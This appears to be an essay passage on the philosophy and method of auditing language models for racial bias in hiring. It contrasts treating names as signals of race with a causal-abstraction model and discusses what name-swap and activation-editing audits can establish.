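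### Treating the name as a signal

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts that race is socially constructed but denies that this rules out a causal test. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. People have decided that originals are worth more than near-perfect copies, so the value of authenticity is a social fact. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but a researcher can change the evidence that buyers receive. If buyers then offer less for the same painting, authenticity affects the price, even though it is distinct from the evidence for it.

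In an audit, the name signals the candidate's race. The researcher replaces it with a name the candidate would plausibly have had if he belonged to the other group. This works only because names indicate race fairly reliably outside the experiment. Any difference in the results then counts as an effect of race transmitted through the name.

If the auditor changes Jamal to Greg but leaves his membership in the association of Black engineers on the résumé, the model may still infer that the candidate is Black. Weinberger makes the same point about a college or neighbourhood that reveals a candidate's race after the name has changed. The auditor could remove the membership as well as changing the name, which gives the 2-point difference between Jamal with the membership and Greg without it. But the membership may also show commitment to the profession, in which case removing it would take away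 a qualification.

Replacing an association for Black engineers with a general engineering society would keep some of the information about a person's professional involvement. The auditor would assume that this involvement is a qualification and that the association's link to Black engineers only signals race. Weinberger agrees that such choices need a moral judgement. For example, an auditor who holds qualifications fixed assumes that employers may fairly consider them even if race influenced them.

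He also accepts that some cases have too many signals for a clear test. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, researchers restaged it with the candidates' genders swapped and had the actors copy the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male version of Hillary Clinton and wondered why he smiled so much. This could mean that viewers had not held Clinton's gender against her, but people also judge a smile differently in a man and a woman. If the researchers had adjusted the smile, they might have had to adjust the voice, posture and jokes too, with no obvious place to stop.

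A short résumé with a name at the top is much easier to test than a debate, and the interview transcripts that Gaebler and colleagues used fall in between. Even after redaction, a model might rate the same confident answer differently when it is attributed to a woman. Whether the auditor should also adjust the answer depends on whether they consider that reaction part of the bias.

Weinberger thinks discrimination law would be unworkable without causal tests. US employers can usually reject someone out of personal dislike, so a court has to distinguish that from rejection because of race. If changing a candidate's race meant changing everything about him, no one could draw this distinction. But Weinberger's account doesn't separate race from class, and he doubts that experiments alone can.

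### Race as a summary of other features

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) doubt that treating names as signals solves the problem. If names, colleges and social position are only signals of race, then race itself consists of little more than appearance and ancestry. That contradicts the view in steps 2 and 3 of Kohler-Hausmann's argument. Mossé and colleagues propose a model in which these features can be part of race and race can still be a cause.

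One argument starts with a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Both explanations are correct, but the first is more specific. Crimson and red don't belong in a single causal diagram as separate variables, because an object can't change from red to blue and stay crimson. A causal diagram normally requires that each variable can change separately, a property called modularity.

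Mossé and colleagues put the two levels in separate diagrams and connect them with a rule, called an alignment, that matches detailed values to general ones. For example, crimson and scarlet correspond to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. Race belongs to the general level, and features such as name, education and work history belong to the detailed level. Changing a name can then be a way of changing race, just as changing crimson to cyan is a way of changing red to blue.

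For an audit to measure the effect of race in this sense, the change in race and the change in the résumé must have the same effect:

P(callback | white) − P(callback | Black) = P(callback | Greg's résumé) − P(callback | Jamal's résumé)

Here P is the probability of a callback when someone sets the race or the résumé to the value shown. The equation holds only if different ways of making the same general change have the same effect, a condition Mossé and colleagues call causal consistency. The bird meets this condition because it reacts the same way to every shade of red and ignores every shade of blue.

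The model in the engineering example doesn't meet this condition. If both the name and the membership are part of race, the three changes described earlier are all ways of changing a candidate from white to Black, and they shift the score by +1, −1 and +2 points. Mossé and colleagues would accept approximate consistency, where the average effect is close to nearly all of the separate effects, but the average here is 0.67 points, which is far from −1. Race would then be too coarse a description to predict how this model scores candidates.

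Mossé and colleagues also require that the people being compared have a claim to similar treatment. Suppose an auditor compares a Black engineer and a white engineer whose résumés both list membership in an association of Black engineers. Some critics would call this comparison strange because very few real applicants may match the white engineer's résumé. Mossé and colleagues allow it if the auditor can argue that the white member deserves the same treatment as the Black member. To show that there is no discrimination, an auditor would need to check every comparison that matters morally.

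Whether Jamal, a Black job applicant, would have scored higher if he had been white is a different question from whether he would have scored higher if being Black had a different meaning in society. Editing a résumé can help answer only the first question, because a language model has already learned the existing social meanings of race from its training data.

### What the auditor of a language model can establish

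Swapping the name in a language model's prompt leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so it measures the effect of that edit on that model with that prompt. This effect is well defined regardless of what race is, and defining it doesn't require imagining a real person living a different life.

The result is harder to describe as the effect of race in general. The perception reply assumes that how the decision-maker comes to perceive a candidate's race doesn't matter, and the causal-abstraction model requires different changes in race to have similar effects. Tonneau and colleagues found that different signals of race often gave conflicting results, so an auditor can't assume that a result for names also holds for dialect or association membership.

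Editing a model's internal activations doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) searched models' activations for a part that represents race in admissions and hiring decisions, and tested whether changing that part gave the same answer as changing the name in the prompt. Like the race direction that Karvonen and Marks edited, that part may include class too, so changing it may change more than race.

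A model's associations with race can also change during training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that alignment, the training that shapes a model's behaviour, shifted internal representations of race and gender towards higher hiring odds and those of disability towards lower odds. The same edit to a résumé may therefore trigger different associations in two versions of a model.

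For names alone, the philosophical dispute often makes little practical difference. If a model rejects Jamal and accepts Greg with the same résumé, most people will object whether the cause was race, class or both, because a name isn't evidence of how well someone can do the job. The dispute matters more for membership in the association, which a model could reasonably value as professional experience. Hu (2024) discusses this problem for algorithms in general in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, and argues that separating the causal effects of race can't settle when a decision based on a correlated feature is a decision based on race.

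The auditor in the example should therefore report all four scores and say which comparison they consider unfair, and why. An average effect of the name could hide that the model gives Greg 3 points for belonging to the association and Jamal only 1.
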